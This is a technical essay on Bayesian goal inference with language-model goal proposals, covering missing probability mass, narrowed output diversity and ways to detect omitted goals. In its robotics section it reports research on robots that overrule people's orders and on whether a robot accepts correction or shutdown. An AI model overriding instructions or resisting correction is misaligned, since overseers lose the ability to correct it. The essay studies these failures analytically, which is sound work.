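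The posterior probability of every listed goal is too high by the same factor, 1 / (1 − M), which is 1 / .369 = 2.71 in the kettle example. The factor cancels when we compare two listed goals, so the odds between them stay correct.

| Goal | True posterior | Posterior if the model proposes only three goals |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | .200 | .543 |
| Coffee | .120 | .326 |
| Noodles | .048 | .130 |
| Hot-water bottle | .601 | 0 |
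| Descaling | .030 | 0 |

The odds of tea over coffee are still five to three, which is correct, so an assistant that only had to choose between those two drinks would lose nothing.

The total variation distance between the computed posterior and the true one is exactly the missing mass, M. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities in the two distributions. The probabilities of the listed goals add up to 1 when they should add up to 1 − M, and each is too high, so their differences add up to M. The omitted goals get zero when their probabilities should add up to M, so their differences also add up to M, which makes the sum 2M and the distance M.

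This distance is also the largest error the system can make on any yes-or-no question about the goal. The error is that large when the question is whether the person wants something not on the list, because the system gives that a probability of zero. On other questions the error is smaller. For instance, the probability that the person will need a mug for tea or coffee is .321, but the system calculates .870 from the short list.

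Both results assume that the system scores the listed goals correctly, so mistakes in the priors or likelihoods add further error. The system also can't use the results to find M, because it can compute Z_C but not Z.

Other measures of distance penalize omissions more heavily. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested how well language models update probabilities, and scored them by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the correct posterior to the model's. That divergence is infinite if the model gives zero probability to any hypothesis that is still possible, so they raised every probability to at least one in a million before computing it. They chose this direction of the divergence because they think that discarding a hypothesis that is still possible does more harm in science than being slow to drop one that has been ruled out.

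### Goals not yet drawn and goals never drawn

A goal can be missing from the list of hypotheses because the system stopped sampling too soon or because the language model would never have proposed it. The list looks the same in both cases, but more sampling can fix only the first.

If the model proposes a goal at rate q, n separate requests all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The model proposes the hot-water bottle at a rate of .009, so the probability of missing it is .91 after 10 requests and .40 after 100. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires 332 requests. For descaling, which the model proposes at a rate of .001, the same chance requires 2,995.

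A goal adds its posterior probability to the missing mass whenever all n draws miss it. The expected missing mass is therefore

average M = Σ p(g|a) · (1 − q(g|a))ⁿ

In the sum over all goals, a goal's posterior determines how much is lost if it is omitted, and its proposal rate determines how likely that is. Goals with a high posterior and a low proposal rate therefore contribute most to the average loss. In the kettle example, the bottle accounts for nearly nine tenths of that average at both 10 and 100 draws.

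The table gives the expected missing mass for the language model in the kettle example and for three other proposers. The first never proposes the bottle and proposes tea instead, the second proposes goals in proportion to the prior, and the third proposes them in proportion to the true posterior.

| Draws | Kettle table's rates | Bottle never proposed | In proportion to the prior | In proportion to the true posterior |
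|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | .62 | .67 | .40 | .11 |
| 100 | .27 | .63 | .005 | .002 |
| 1,000 | .01 | .61 | below .001 | below .001 |

Missing mass averages .27 at 100 draws, but almost no single batch is near that average. About 40% of batches lack the bottle and have a missing mass of at least .60, and nearly all the rest have .03 or less. An assistant that draws one batch almost always gets either a nearly complete answer or a mostly wrong one.

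In the third column, the missing mass falls towards .601 as n grows. Goals outside the support of the proposal distribution have a proposal rate of zero, so sampling misses them for any number of draws n, and the error cannot fall below their total posterior.

Some systems use the samples to decide when to stop. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) describes a system for automated experiments that samples hypotheses in batches from a small language model, sorts them into families, and stops sampling when the distribution over families stabilises. A larger model then uses the collection to write a main hypothesis and some alternatives. Repeated sampling guards against settling on whatever a single request returns, but the distribution can stabilise before a rare goal is proposed. In the kettle example, the shares would settle near 70% tea, 25% coffee and 4% noodles with or without a bottle, because one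 bottle among a hundred suggestions moves them by only one percentage point.

### Whether the error corrects itself

There are four common reasons for thinking that a missing goal is a temporary or minor problem. Each is partly right.

More evidence can't bring in a missing goal, because Bayes' rule only moves probability between the goals on the list. Suppose the person now folds back the duvet, which is fifty times as probable under the bottle goal as under any other. This action is equally probable under tea, coffee and noodles, so the system still gives tea .543. The true posterior for tea falls to .007, and the missing mass rises from .631 to .988.

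Evidence can also make the system surer of a wrong answer. Suppose instead that the person leaves the coffee jar and the noodles on the shelf, and that the probability of this is .05 if they want coffee or noodles and .90 otherwise. Tea's true posterior rises from .200 to .238. On the short list it rises to .955, because all the probability that coffee and noodles lose goes to tea.

More accurate Bayesian arithmetic doesn't recover a missing goal either. Filbry and colleagues found that recent language models with a reasoning mode computed nearly exact posteriors over eight invented classes of protein, but the prompt listed all eight classes. They also had models play Twenty Questions with animals, where nobody can list every possible answer. One of their measures compares the model's probabilities with the correct ones over the same working list, so it could be perfect even if the right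 animal were missing from that list. Their other measure, the probability given to the right animal, reflects the omission.

For that game, they have the language model add new animals to the list after each answer. They call this a necessary deviation from strict Bayesian updating, under which the list could only shrink.

Importance weights apply only to goals that were drawn, so if no goal in a batch involves a hot-water bottle, they cannot correct the omission. They help only when a similar goal was drawn, as when one reason for filling a hot-water bottle stands in for the unsampled ones.

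**Proposing again** is the best of the four, and it works when the new evidence changes what the model proposes. If seeing the duvet raises the bottle's proposal rate to .30, ten new draws will miss it only 3% of the time. If the rate stays at .009, five rounds of ten draws will still all miss the bottle 64% of the time.

The word-puzzle model of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues shows how much it matters that proposals respond to new actions. Someone stacks lettered blocks, and the model guesses the word. Seeing "i" placed on top of "nk", it may propose "pink", but if the next move puts "t" on top of "p", that guess stops making sense. The model proposes new words after every move, and with larger samples it tends not to stay misled by early moves. People were more likely to keep their first guesses.

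The study compared several ways of making the proposals. With two samples, a method that tried to complete the tower just built gave the true word an average probability of .163, while one that picked any word-like tower in view gave it .115. With fifty samples, the gap narrowed to .176 against .160, so drawing more samples partly made up for giving less weight to the latest move.

A goal proposed late should also be scored on the actions that came before it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' algorithm does this by working out how someone with that goal would have acted from the start and comparing the result with all the actions so far. An assistant that scored the hot-water bottle goal only on actions taken after it was proposed would ignore the evidence of the towel. Even a correct proposal can come too late to be useful if the assistant has already poured the water into a teapot.

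A goal that the model rarely proposes has a low probability under q, but it can still have a high posterior probability, which is what matters for M. The hot-water bottle makes up 0.9% of the proposals and 60% of the posterior. Its prior is only .05, so someone who sees a list without it may think that little is lost, but the towel raised its probability to .60.

The argument is sound for a model that proposes goals in proportion to the true posterior. The goals it misses tend to be improbable, and ten draws leave out only .11 of the posterior on average. But a designer who knew the proposals were that good could just count how often the model proposed each goal and wouldn't need Bayesian scoring.

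### What an assistant does with a short list

Whether an inflated probability does harm depends on what the assistant uses it for. Suppose the assistant can make tea, which is worth 4 if the person wants tea and −3 if they don't, or wait, which is worth 0. On the short list, tea has a probability of .543, so making it has an expected value of .543 × 4 − .457 × 3 = 0.80, and the assistant makes it. Under the true posterior, tea has a probability of .200, so the expected value is .200 × 4 − .800 × 3 = −1.60, and the assistant should have waited.

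In general, the true expected value of an action splits into two parts:

value = (1 − M) · (value averaged over the listed goals) + M · (value averaged over the omitted goals)

For the tea, this is .369 × 0.80 − .631 × 3 = −1.60, as before. The assistant computes only the average over the listed goals.

Making tea is worthwhile when its probability exceeds 3/7, or .429. The true probability is .543 × (1 − M), so making tea is the right choice as long as M is below 1 − .429/.543 = .21. If the penalty for an unwanted pot of tea were only 0.5, the limit would be .80, and making tea would be sensible even with the current short list.

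M doesn't matter for some actions, such as topping up the kettle, which helps with every goal in the table, listed or not. For other actions, even a very small M can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose the list contains every goal except descaling, so M is only .030, and the assistant is about to pour a drink from a kettle that may contain descaler. If that mistake has a utility of −200, the omitted goal contributes −6 to the expected value of pouring. The listed goals can contribute at most 3.9, even if each is worth the full 4, so an assistant that scores only the listed goals would wrongly pour the drink.

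An assistant that is unsure of the goal can ask a question, but a short list of proposed goals also affects which questions look worth asking. A standard way to choose is by expected information gain, the average amount of uncertainty the answer would remove. For a yes-or-no question with a reliable answer, the maximum is one bit, reached when yes and no are equally likely. On the short list, "Is it for tea?" scores .99 bits, close to the maximum, while "Is it to warm the bed?" scores zero because the answer is no for every goal on the list. Under the true posterior, the bed question is worth more, at .97 bits compared with .72 for the tea question.

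The assistant asks about tea, and the person truthfully says no. The assistant removes tea and renormalises, which gives coffee a probability of .71. The true figure is .15, but the assistant is about to make coffee.

*BED-LLM* (2025), a method for choosing questions by expected information gain, faces a version of this problem. One of its two ways to generate questions is to show the language model the current hypotheses and ask for questions that split them into roughly equal groups. The paper warns that this risks overfitting to the listed hypotheses. It reports that the approach was effective when the possible answers were discrete, but less so when they were complex and overlapping, as goals often are. The other way shows the model only the conversation so far, which leaves room for questions that the listed hypotheses would not suggest.

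An open question such as "What are you getting ready?" avoids the problem, because the answer can name a goal that isn't on the assistant's list. It is harder to score in advance, because the assistant would have to predict the answer from that same list. *BED-LLM* uses only multiple-choice questions to keep the calculation simple. An assistant that does the same needs a "something else" option and a reason to expect that people will sometimes choose it.

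### When a robot's model of what people want is incomplete

Roboticists studied this kind of error before language models began to propose goals. In their systems, a designer decides in advance which aspects of a task a person might care about, and the robot learns how much weight to give each one. If the person cares about something else, the hypothesis space is misspecified and the robot cannot infer the true goal.

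Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, asked twelve people to guide a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, keeping the cup away from their own bodies. The robot's model included only movement efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. The robot also estimated how well its hypotheses fitted. From one starting position, none of them explained the movements, and the robot remained unsure. From another, some routes that avoided the person also happened to avoid the laptop, and from these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop.

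Like tea in the kettle example, the laptop is a listed goal that explains the behaviour fairly well. Combining all twelve demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence, because other people had passed close to the laptop on their way round. Varied evidence could therefore reduce support for the wrong goal, but it couldn't add the true goal to the list.

A second experiment had people correct the arm while it moved. In some tasks they tried to turn a tilted cup upright, but the robot's model didn't include the cup's angle. A conventional learning rule treats every push as information about something in the model, so it changed how close the robot kept to the table, though nobody had asked for that. Bobu and colleagues compared this rule with one that discounts pushes the model can't explain. The second rule did significantly better when the person cared about something outside the model, and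 the two did about equally well otherwise. The second rule only kept the robot from learning the wrong thing, though, and the robot still didn't learn to hold the cup upright.

A related error can occur in the likelihood. The Boltzmann formula compares what the person did with everything else they could have done, so it needs a list of actions as well as a list of goals. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because they notice only the flashy packet. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw the cheap packet will conclude that they like paying more.

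In simulations on small grids, Freedman and colleagues varied which options the robot believed the person had. When the robot's list left out some of the real options but included the best one, the robot tended to be overconfident. When the list included options the person didn't have, it tended to be underconfident. In every condition, the robot's later choices were typically no worse for these errors, which were often too small to change what it did. But a few cases were very bad, and in the worst the robot came to believe the opposite of the truth. Errors in the list of options can thus push a belief in either direction, whereas leaving out a goal always inflates the probabilities of the remaining goals.

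*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines how an incomplete model affects a robot's willingness to follow orders. In its simulations, a person sometimes gives poor orders. The robot infers from past orders what the person cares about, then does whatever it thinks would serve them best. With a correct model, it does at least as well as a robot that always obeys, because it can overrule the person's mistakes.

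When its model lacked features, the robot obeyed less often than it should have, and could do worse than one that followed every order. This is because it carries out an order only if the order is the best action under some hypothesis it can represent. An assistant that knows only about drinks and noodles might treat "bring the kettle upstairs" as a slip of the tongue. So when the true goal is omitted, even telling the assistant what you want can fail to correct it.

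*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) extends this setting to a robot whose whole formula for what the person values may be wrong, and examines whether the robot still accepts correction. The robot acts on its formula and uses people's behavior only to estimate the formula's unknown parameters. Unless someone hard-codes obedience to a shutdown instruction, the instruction affects the robot's behavior only through what it implies about those parameters.

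Milli and colleagues also tested the opposite mistake, giving the robot features that the person didn't care about. The robot became more obedient than it would have been with the correct model, still did better than one that simply obeyed, and in the long run gained as much as it could have. They conclude that it is far better to include too many features than too few. These were simulations with randomly generated features and a person who followed the robot's model of human error exactly, so the size of the difference may not carry over to a kitchen, though the direction probably does. Unless the prior is flat, an implausible extra goal gets a low score and only adds some computation, while leaving out a goal can mean losing the one that would have received most of the posterior.

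## Why language models leave out plausible goals, and ways to widen their proposals

An implausible extra goal does much less harm than a missing one, so it is worth widening the range of goals the language model proposes. The best way to do this depends on what made the range narrow. Most of the research concerns creative writing, questions with many valid answers, or puzzles about hidden rules. Very little of it tests goals, so its numbers don't carry over directly to inferring what a person is trying to do.

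### What people write about

Language models learn from text, and people probably write about making tea more often than about filling a hot-water bottle. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured how lopsided models' output can be by asking 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. The answers also included 36 other comparisons, such as a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle, but most were rare.

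The river is an old metaphor for time, so the models may be reproducing how people write. Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't check whether they were, because they suspected that language models had written most of the "human" answers collected in a small pilot. Even if the models did match human writing, that would be a problem for goal inference, for the same reason as in the example of the neighbour digging in the garden after dark.

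Frequency in text can't explain everything, though. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly names Valparaíso, Chile, when asked for a random city, even though people surely write far more about London or Paris.

### Training towards one good answer

Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training. They usually fine-tune it on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then with rewards for correct ones. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers release a copy after each stage. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the changes in variety as percentages of the base model's variety.

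| Training route | Example answers | Preference pairs | Rewards | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning version | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Direct-answer version | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Rewards only | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The reasoning version learned from example answers written by only two other models, while the direct-answer version had more varied sources. Karouzos and colleagues therefore attribute much of the loss to the training data. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data, because the direct-answer version started from the fine-tuned reasoning version.

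On story writing, the reasoning version's stories became more varied in wording (the score rose from .23 to .80) but less varied in meaning (.54 to .20). A goal proposer that behaved the same way would produce a long list of different sentences that named only a few goals. Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, and losing those is an improvement. When the comparison was limited to correct answers, 38% of the drop in variety remained on one coding benchmark and 83% on a test of following instructions.

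Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the narrowing to the people who rate answers during training. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct, and found that the raters tended to call the more typical answer more helpful. "Typical" here means more probable under a base model. If α is the strength of this preference and β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the base model during training, then among equally good answers the trained model should propose goals at the rate

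q(g) ∝ q_base(g)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose a base model ignored the towel and proposed the five kettle goals in proportion to the prior, so that 5% of its suggestions were the hot-water bottle. If α equals β, then γ is 2, so training squares each rate and rescales the results to sum to 1. Tea rises from .50 to .70, coffee falls from .30 to .25, and the bottle falls from .05 to .007. These rates are close to the proposal rates in the kettle table. A preference for familiar answers can reduce the bottle from one suggestion in 20 to one in 140 without anyone judging it a bad answer. The formula assumes that training reaches its theoretical optimum, which real training may not.

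Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use alone can't restore lost variety in a model's answers, based on the finding that turning off the model's visible reasoning left variety unchanged and lowered accuracy. They didn't test prompts that ask for several answers. Zhang and colleagues did so on a poetry task with the open model Tulu 3. The variety of its single answers fell from 45.4% in the base model to 10.8% after preference training, but asking for five answers with probabilities kept variety at around 30%. So the trained model can produce some of the alternatives when asked this way. *PRISM* (2026) still describes repeated samples returning to the same few answers.

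### Cues in the prompt and the list so far

A language model may suggest goals about drinks if the prompt begins with a kettle, or about washing if it ends with a towel. The best evidence that salient cues mislead a goal proposer comes from the word puzzle of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who designed some rounds so that the early moves suggested a word that exact Bayesian inference would not favor. Their proposer used letter statistics, not a language model, so the result shows that such cues can mislead a proposer but does not measure the effect in language models.

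Asking for a list can help because its items depend on one another, which makes repeats less likely. In the metaphor experiment, 132 of the 750 answers listed several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in these lists. The benefit varies by task. Zhang and colleagues had people rate the difference between two outputs on a scale from 1 to 4. Asking for a list raised the average rating from 1.83 to 2.93 for jokes, but only from 1.90 to 2.07 for poems.

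The dependence of later items on earlier ones can also keep a list on one theme. A list that starts with tea and coffee may continue with hot chocolate, herbal tea and instant soup, and reach ten items that are all found in the kitchen.

### Why a second model adds less than expected

If one model leaves out the hot-water bottle, others may leave it out too, because different models often give similar answers to open-ended requests. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers from each of 25 models to 100 such requests and compared the answers using embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. The average similarity between different models' answers to the same request was between .71 and .82, whereas answers to unrelated requests scored between .1 and .2.

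The gap between those figures exaggerates how similar the answers are. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that answers to the same request have similarity scores of about .70 to .72 even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, because they share a topic, length and style. Some excess similarity remained, since pairs of answers to the same request passed .8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

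*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested pooling answers from different models, using 18 open models. It measured coverage, which is the total quality of the distinct answers in a set of 50, divided by the highest total such a set could reach. On 1,000 real user requests, the best single model reached 23.8%, and the best two models, contributing 25 answers each, reached 25.6%. On a smaller set of curated questions, the pair did slightly worse than the single model, at 45.6% against 47.0%.

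Choosing the best model for each user request would have raised coverage to 33.0%, so the models have different strengths. But this requires knowing in advance which model will do best, and a program trained to predict that reached 26.3%.

Pooling two models by splitting requests evenly between them averages their proposal rates. If both propose the hot-water bottle 0.9% of the time, the pooled rate is still 0.9%. If the second proposes it 5% of the time, the pooled rate is about 3%, which is better than using the first model alone but worse than using only the second.

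### Whether the right hypothesis appears at all

Variety scores don't measure whether a list contains the right answer. Studies of rule induction, in which a model has to find the rule behind some examples, come closer to measuring this. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023) called language models "phenomenal hypothesis proposers" when conventional software filtered their suggestions. But in *An Incomplete Loop* (2024), most models produced correct hypotheses only 10 to 20% of the time when they had to work out vocabulary from examples.

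*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin et al., 2025) uses puzzles for which every valid hypothesis can be listed. In one, the model sees which parts of a small network respond when each part is disturbed, and must propose wiring diagrams that explain the responses. In a version with 160 valid diagrams, GPT-5 made 160 proposals. All were valid, but some were repeats, so they covered only 71.2% of the valid diagrams. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 72.4% and Grok 4 covered 57.7%.

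Chen and colleagues call this mode collapse, but GPT-5 and Gemini did better than chance. Picking at random 160 times from the 160 diagrams, with repeats allowed, would cover about 63% of them on average. The models could have covered more by avoiding repeats, since the prompt includes earlier proposals.

The results on logical rules are more worrying, because in ordinary use none of the seven models found a valid rule that needed more than three logical operators. Tripling the number of proposals didn't reliably help, and Gemini's coverage fell by about ten percentage points. Whole groups of valid hypotheses seemed to be out of reach. The tests used models from 2025 and earlier, and newer ones may cover more. Nobody knows whether unusual goals are out of reach in the same way. Filling a hot-water bottle is a simple goal, but a plan with several purposes, such as making tea and saving the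 rest of the water for the bottle, might be complicated.

### Ways to widen the proposals

A system can widen its proposals by changing the sampling settings, the prompt or the source of the suggestions. If it uses importance weighting, it then needs q, the probability of proposing each goal, calculated over all the sources combined, as in a defensive mixture. It doesn't need q if it scores each distinct goal once.

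| Method | Effect on q | Implausible candidates to score | How to find q afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Flattens the choice of each word | Many, including nonsense | Token probabilities or counts at the new setting |
| Categories before goals | Spreads suggestions across kinds of goal | Those from categories that don't fit | Add up the routes through every category |
| Hiding part of the evidence | Removes the pull of the hidden action | Goals that the hidden action rules out | Count under each prompt, then average |
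| Personas | Mixes several viewpoints | Goals typical of the persona only | Count under each persona, then average |
| Asking for unlikely goals | Reduces common goals, perhaps to zero | Many, by design | Count, and keep an ordinary prompt in the mix |
| Several models | Averages the models' rates | Few | Find each goal's rate under every model |
| A program or household records | Adds goals that the model may never suggest | Most of them, for a program that combines words | Usually exact |

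**Temperature** acts on one token at a time in a language model, not on whole goals. Banayeeanzade and colleagues studied 14 models and found that sensible and nonsensical next tokens are often mixed together in the model's ranking, so much of the probability that leaves the top-ranked token goes to nonsensical ones. These losses multiply as the text gets longer. Temperature would work well if it acted on whole goals. A temperature of 2 would then replace each goal's rate with its square root and rescale, which would raise the hot-water bottle from .009 to .057 and cancel a γ of 2.

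Their test with US states shows a milder version of the problem. The model ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones but gave most of the probability to a few valid ones. Keeping exactly the right number of tokens at each step could produce every state and nothing else, but no standard setting identified that number. For open-ended goals, nobody knows the number. In rule induction, *Generating Diverse Hypotheses for Inductive Reasoning* (2024) found that raising the temperature improved variety and accuracy up to a point, but beyond that the text degenerated.

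**Asking for categories** means prompting the model for kinds of purpose, such as drinks, food, warmth and cleaning, and then for goals within each. If each category gets a quarter of the requests, and the model suggests the bottle in 60% of its answers about warmth, the bottle's overall rate is .25 × .60 = .15. The system sets the category shares, so it only has to estimate the rate within each category. If a goal can appear in more than one category, the system multiplies share by rate for each and adds the results. *Generating Diverse Hypotheses for Inductive Reasoning* reports significant gains over repeated independent sampling for Mixture of Concepts, a method of this kind.

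Chen and colleagues tried something similar by asking for rules at each level of complexity in turn. Coverage improved for four of the seven models, and Grok 4 went from finding none of the complicated rules to 17% of them. But DeepSeek-R1's coverage fell from 25.6% to 6.4%. The experiment also used the true number of valid rules at each level to divide up the requests, and an assistant in a kitchen wouldn't know that number.

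**Hiding evidence** from some of the prompts can help the model propose goals it would otherwise miss because of the most salient action. If a prompt mentions a cold bedroom and a towel but no kettle, the model is unlikely to suggest making tea. It will also suggest taking a shower and drying wet hair, which the planner will reject because neither needs boiling water. Hiding evidence doesn't reduce accuracy as long as the likelihood still covers all the actions. None of the experiments above tested this method on goals.

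**Personas and requests for unusual answers** reduce the share of the most common suggestion more reliably than they add new suggestions. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings on 12 topics. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to work out what most language models would say and do something else. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could easily be chance, and the share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify roughly doubled. In the kettle example, shifting suggestions away from tea would still help, because the model already proposes the bottle occasionally.

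**Verbalized Sampling** is the best-tested prompt of this type. It asks for several answers, each with a probability, and can also ask for only answers with a probability below some threshold, such as .10. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the threshold on creative tasks, variety increased. They also tested the prompt without a threshold on 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, such as naming a US state. With 100 answers per question, it covered more of the correct answers than the other prompts they tried, and nearly all of its answers were correct.

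Much of the benefit of Verbalized Sampling may come from asking for a list. In the human ratings, jokes scored 2.93 with a plain list and 3.01 with Verbalized Sampling, though the gap was wider for poems (2.07 against 2.39). Liu and colleagues likewise found that a single prompt asking for all the answers gave the most varied set. A system shouldn't rely only on a prompt for unlikely goals, because it might leave out likely ones, such as making tea when someone boils a kettle.

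**Other sources** can supply goals that a language model never suggests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could compare their model with exact inference over every English word that the blocks could spell, because a dictionary is finite. No such list exists for household goals. A program that pairs verbs with objects proposes each goal with a known probability, but most of its goals are absurd. Records of the household's past activities give a shorter, more sensible list but leave out anything new.

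A later filter can remove the goals that a wider proposal added. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024) describes a system in which a language model adds goals during a conversation and removes those it classifies as unlikely, undesirable or unsafe. If the same model gives the hot-water bottle goal too low a probability, it may remove that goal before the planner can take the towel into account. Removing undesirable goals may also be a mistake, because people sometimes have them. An assistant can keep such a goal as a possible explanation and still refuse to help with it.

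### Probabilities stated beside the suggestions

With Verbalized Sampling, a model writes a probability beside each goal it proposes, such as .55 for "make tea" and .05 for "fill a hot-water bottle". The model generates these numbers as text, without counting how often it proposes each goal, so they can't be assumed to be the proposal rates when applying Bayes' rule. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) calls a printed probability "a separate observable channel" from the probability of the text itself.

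The distribution a language model states can differ a good deal from the one obtained by sampling its answers. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared the two on nine tasks about human behaviour. Most general-purpose models came closer to the human data when they stated the distribution. Centaur-70B, a model specialised in human behaviour, ranked second on sampled answers and last on stated distributions.

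Using the probabilities a model states as proposal rates produces wrong weights. Suppose every reply lists tea with a probability of .55, and 40% of replies list the bottle with a probability of .05. Prior times likelihood is .0100 for tea and .0300 for the bottle. Dividing by the stated probabilities gives tea a weight of .0100 / .55 = .018 per reply. The bottle gets .0300 / .05 = .60 when listed, or .24 per reply on average. The odds for the bottle over tea are then about thirteen to one instead of three to one. Dividing by the share of replies that list each goal, which is 1 for tea and .40 for the bottle, gives averages of .0100 and .0300 and restores the correct odds. A system can estimate those shares by sending the same prompt many times.

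The model states its probabilities after reading about the kettle and the towel, so at best they estimate the posterior. Using them as a prior and multiplying by the likelihood would count the evidence twice. An instruction to list only goals with probabilities below .10 distorts them further, because five such numbers add up to less than .5 whatever the person is doing.

Zhang and colleagues checked some stated probabilities against a reference. For US states, Claude 4 Sonnet's numbers, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often each state appears in RedPajama, a large collection of training text. This is good evidence that the model can describe what people write, but not that it can describe what they do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) also cites a review which found that stated confidence is less reliable than the confidence implied by token probabilities, and more prone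 to overconfidence.

An assistant could still use the numbers to decide which goals to send to the planner first. If the order is wrong, the planner evaluates the hot-water bottle later, but the bottle's score doesn't change.

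## How a system can tell that a goal is missing

Suppose a system asks the language model for ten goals and gets tea seven times and coffee three times. The hot-water bottle, noodles and descaling are missing, though together they hold .68 of the true posterior. The system can't tell this from the batch. Each tea has a weight of .014 and each coffee .024, which are similar enough that the effective sample size is 9.4 out of 10. Good-Turing estimation, a standard way to estimate how much a sample has missed, gives zero.

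### What Good-Turing estimation measures

Alan Turing and Irving Good worked on estimating the unseen share at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts. They divided the number of items that appear exactly once by the number of draws. Geneticists need the same quantity to decide how many more genomes to sequence.

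To see why the method works, take one suggestion out of the batch and check whether the other nine include the same goal. They lack it only if that goal came up once. The share of goals seen once is therefore the share of draws that would have been new to the rest of the batch, which is a reasonable guess at how often the next draw will be new. Its average over many batches of n draws is

Σ q(g|a) · (1 − q(g|a))ⁿ⁻¹

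This is the average probability of the goals still unseen after n − 1 draws, measured under q(g|a), the rate at which the language model proposes each goal. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines the missing mass of a sample in the same way, using one distribution both to produce the draws and to measure what they missed. In goal inference, the draws come from the proposal distribution, but the loss that matters is the posterior probability of the goals they missed. In the kettle example, ten draws miss on average .05 of the proposal distribution and .62 of the posterior, and a hundred draws miss .005 and .27.

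The estimate of zero is also slightly wrong as an estimate of the unseen proposals, which make up .05. Small samples allow much larger errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than

1/n + 2.42 · √( ln(4/γ) / n )

At 95% confidence, this guarantee allows an error of up to .52 for 100 draws and .16 for 1,000. For ten draws the limit is above 1, so there is no guarantee. The typical error is smaller, since the guarantee covers the worst case. Even a perfect estimate here would be .05 rather than .68.

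Importance weights don't reliably fix this problem. If the system adds up the weights of the goals seen once and divides by n, the result equals, on average, the total prior times likelihood of the goals that n − 1 draws would miss. But the estimate can be misleading for a single batch. About 37% of batches of 100 contain exactly one hot-water bottle, and in those the estimate implies that some 64% of the posterior is missing, although the bottle is on the list. In the 40% of batches with no bottle, the bottle contributes nothing to the estimate.

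Good-Turing estimation is still useful for checking whether a source is likely to produce more new items. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) uses it to estimate, for each of several sources, the chance that another request will return a new item of interest. A goal-inference system could compare prompts in the same way. If a prompt about warmth keeps producing goals seen only once and the ordinary prompt has stopped doing so, further requests should use the prompt about warmth.

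### "Something else" as a hypothesis

A system can also add a single entry covering every goal not on the list, known as a catch-all hypothesis. The statistician G. A. Barnard thought that "something else" was workable as a hypothesis if one could honestly believe it to be "rather improbable" (reproduced in *G.A. Barnard*, 2014). In the kettle example, someone might well believe this at first, since the goals missing from a list of tea, coffee and noodles have only 8% of the prior. Once the towel is taken into account, though, they have 63% of the posterior.

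According to *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016), Abner Shimony proposed a catch-all in 1970 to help Bayesians stay open-minded, and advised against giving it a numerical prior. Kyle Stanford's work on "unconceived alternatives" (2006) made the problem more pressing. Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out its rivals, but later scientists have repeatedly taken seriously theories that never occurred to their predecessors. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* points out that this kind of inference is unwarranted if there is reason to think plausible alternatives are missing. An assistant that becomes 95.5% sure of tea because the person left the coffee and noodles on the shelf makes the same kind of inference.

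The main difficulty is the likelihood. The probability of the behaviour given "something else" is an average over all the unlisted goals, weighted by their priors:

p(a|other) = Σ p(g) · p(a|g) / Σ p(g), summed over every goal g not on the list

For the hot-water bottle and descaling, this is .0315 / .08 = .394. The calculation requires the goals that the system failed to list. Ignoring those goals because their priors are low isn't safe either, a problem that *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008) discusses. The philosopher Wesley Salmon wrote of the "utter intractability" of the catch-all's probability, and many later writers agreed.

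De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that you can know something about an unlisted possibility without being able to name it. In her example, someone is given a wrapped book and can think only of novels and poetry. If they know the giver loves experimental literature, they can infer that the book is probably neither. Likewise, an observer who has never heard of hot-water bottles may know that people making a drink seldom take a towel to the bedroom, and so suspect some other purpose.

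For any behaviour, some conceivable goal would explain it perfectly, so a catch-all scored by its best-fitting goal would outscore every listed goal. Averaging over the unlisted goals prevents this, because most of them explain the towel no better than tea does. The towel should raise the probability of "something else" only to the extent that people commonly have unlisted goals that would explain it.

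### Giving "something else" a number

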